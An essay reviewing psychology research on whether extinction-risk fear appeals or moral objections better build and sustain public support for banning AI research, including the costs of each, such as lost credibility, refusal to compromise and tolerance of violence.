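No published experiment appears to have tested whether an argument from extinction or a moral axiom wins more support for a ban on AI research. The closest experiments each test part of this question.

In "Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms" (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines about AI to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation, which already concerned them more. This is good evidence against the fear that talk of extinction distracts people from those harms. It also suggests that a campaigner who mentions only extinction leaves out what most people worry about most.

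Rabia Kodapanakkal and colleagues compared moral and practical arguments against two other technologies, crime surveillance and hiring algorithms, in three experiments with nearly 5,000 Americans, published in *Psychological Science* in 2022. Both kinds of argument turned people against the technology. The moral arguments also made people see the issue more as a matter of right and wrong and less willing to compromise, while the practical arguments made the issue seem less moral.

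If AI research works the same way, Hoel is wrong that only a moral premise can persuade people, but he may be right that it makes their opposition firmer. The argument from extinction risk is hard to classify as moral or practical, though. The experiment's practical arguments were about things like cost, whereas people who hear that a company may kill their children will probably be morally outraged as well as afraid. The extinction argument might therefore create moral conviction without any axiom about artificial minds.

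A direct experiment would have to measure both how many people an argument persuades and how many of them stay persuaded. Suppose 1,000 people read the argument from extinction and another 1,000 read that it is wrong to make a mind, and that 600 of the first group and 400 of the second then support a ban. After everyone sees a company's claim that it has solved the safety problem, 250 of the first group and 350 of the second still support the ban. The argument from extinction would do better in a poll taken straight after the reading, but a campaign that expects years of reassurance from companies might choose the other. Whether a campaign should want to keep its supporters after a true proof of safety is a separate question, and Soares presumably wouldn't want to.

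People with moral objections can still change their minds, so a campaign based on a moral axiom can lose supporters to its opponents' arguments. Inbar and colleagues reported in their 2019 slides that opposition to GM food responds specifically to "moral countering", or arguments that answer the moral objection. Andrew Luttrell and colleagues found in "Challenging Moral Attitudes With Moral Messages" (2019) that people who saw recycling as a moral matter were moved more by moral arguments against it than by practical ones. An AI company that answers a moral objection with productivity figures will therefore probably fail. It might do better to argue that withholding a medicine from the sick is wrong.

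### What moral conviction costs

People who hold a view as a moral conviction are also more willing to act on it. In the surveys of GM food, absolute opponents were more willing than others to take part in activism. Other psychologists found that people who morally opposed torture were better at resisting pressure from a majority who accepted it. A campaign to stop AI research needs people who will act and resist pressure, because it opposes some of the richest companies in the world.

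But people who see an issue in moral terms are harder to bargain with. Timothy Ryan found in "No Compromise" (2017) that people with moralized attitudes opposed compromises, punished politicians who made them and passed up material gains. Linda Skitka and colleagues found in 2005 that people wanted more distance from anyone who disagreed with their moral convictions, and that groups discussing such issues were less cooperative. Suppose a senator offers a ten-year moratorium on training the largest models in exchange for leaving today's chatbots alone. Soares could accept most of that at once, whereas someone who thinks every chatbot is an abomination may feel that accepting it would make her complicit. Similar refusals in the dispute over embryo research left the United States without a federal ban on cloning children.

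Some studies also link moral conviction to tolerance of violence. Marlon Mooijman and colleagues (2018) studied tweets from the 2015 protests in Baltimore after Freddie Gray died of injuries suffered in police custody. Moral language was more common on days with violence, and the number of moral tweets in an hour predicted arrests in the following hours. In experiments, people found violence at a protest more acceptable if they saw the issue as moral and believed others agreed. The tweets may have reflected the anger without causing it, and most people with strong moral convictions never hurt anyone. Still, leaders who call AI researchers' work an abomination have a particular duty to rule out violence.

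Inzlicht thinks moralizing mainly harms people's judgement. According to Heterodox Academy's *Can We Think Clearly About AI?* (2026), he argues that people who moralize a question overlook the evidence, turn down things that would help them and treat the matter as closed when facts could still settle it. He isn't neutral about AI himself. Introducing Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most*, he called AI "normal technology", which his opponents dispute.

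In August, Oldemburgo de Mello addressed the harder question of whether principled opposition to AI is reasonable, in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* According to Inzlicht's introduction, she agrees that it could be, but asks whether it is, given what we know about AI and about how people come to moralize things. She also criticises Inzlicht's position.

How people came to a belief can't settle whether it is true. Many people turned against child labour because photographs of it upset them, and they were right. But the psychology matters when someone, like Kass, offers revulsion as evidence. If people would have recoiled from any strange new technology that arrived as suddenly as ChatGPT, their recoil is weak evidence about AI in particular.

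Another reply is that some objections may be expressible only in moral language. When Pope Leo XIV raised moral concerns about AI, one venture capitalist answered that government was the real danger, and an economist treated his remarks as a bid for status. Neither addressed his concerns. Similarly, if a woman thinks it wrong to leave her elderly father with a chatbot for company, a study showing that he feels less lonely doesn't address her objection, which may be that his family owes him their own time. If she has to restate this as a claim about his health, she will probably lose the argument, even though her objection wasn't about his health.

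This is a good defence of using moral language, but people who use it still have to check facts. The woman should still want to know whether the chatbot is giving her father dangerous medical advice. The defence also doesn't help much with extinction, because the risk argument can be made in practical terms.

### What fear costs

Frightening messages usually persuade people, at least for a while. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined studies of more than 27,000 people in "Appealing to Fear" (2015) and found that such messages generally changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour. They worked better when they also told people what they could do about the danger. But many of these studies concerned health, where someone can book a test or stop smoking, whereas hardly anyone can personally stop a company from training a superintelligence.

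People may deny a danger if they see no way out of it. In a small experiment by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, "Apocalypse Soon?" (2011), students read articles about global warming that ended either in disaster or with possible solutions. The disastrous ending increased doubts about global warming among students who strongly believed that the world is just. By the same reasoning, campaigners who tell people that AI will kill everyone should probably also describe the treaty that could prevent it.

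Fear may also make people more willing to talk about a problem than to work on it. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested 11 climate messages on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. A message designed to arouse negative emotions increased information sharing on social media the most. None of the 11 persuaded people to do more of a tedious task that paid for planting trees, and several made them do less. Asking people to write a letter to a child who would read it in the future increased support for climate policies the most, but by only 2.6 per cent. Stopping AI research depends more on voters and legislators than on shared posts, so a similar appeal to the future may be worth testing for AI.

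Fear of extinction can also lead to violence. A person who is certain that a laboratory is about to kill his children may regard an attack on it as self-defence, even if he holds no axiom about artificial minds. Yudkowsky and Soares ask for a treaty that governments enforce, not for individuals to act, but frightened people won't always respect that distinction.

A warning that gives a date can also lose credibility once the date passes. Häggström talks about the people AI may kill by 2030, and if nearly everyone is alive in 2031, many will conclude that he was wrong. That would be unfair to anyone who had put the risk at 10 per cent, since they thought survival was 90 per cent likely. But people remember the warning better than the percentage, and they will be less likely to believe the next campaigner who mentions extinction.
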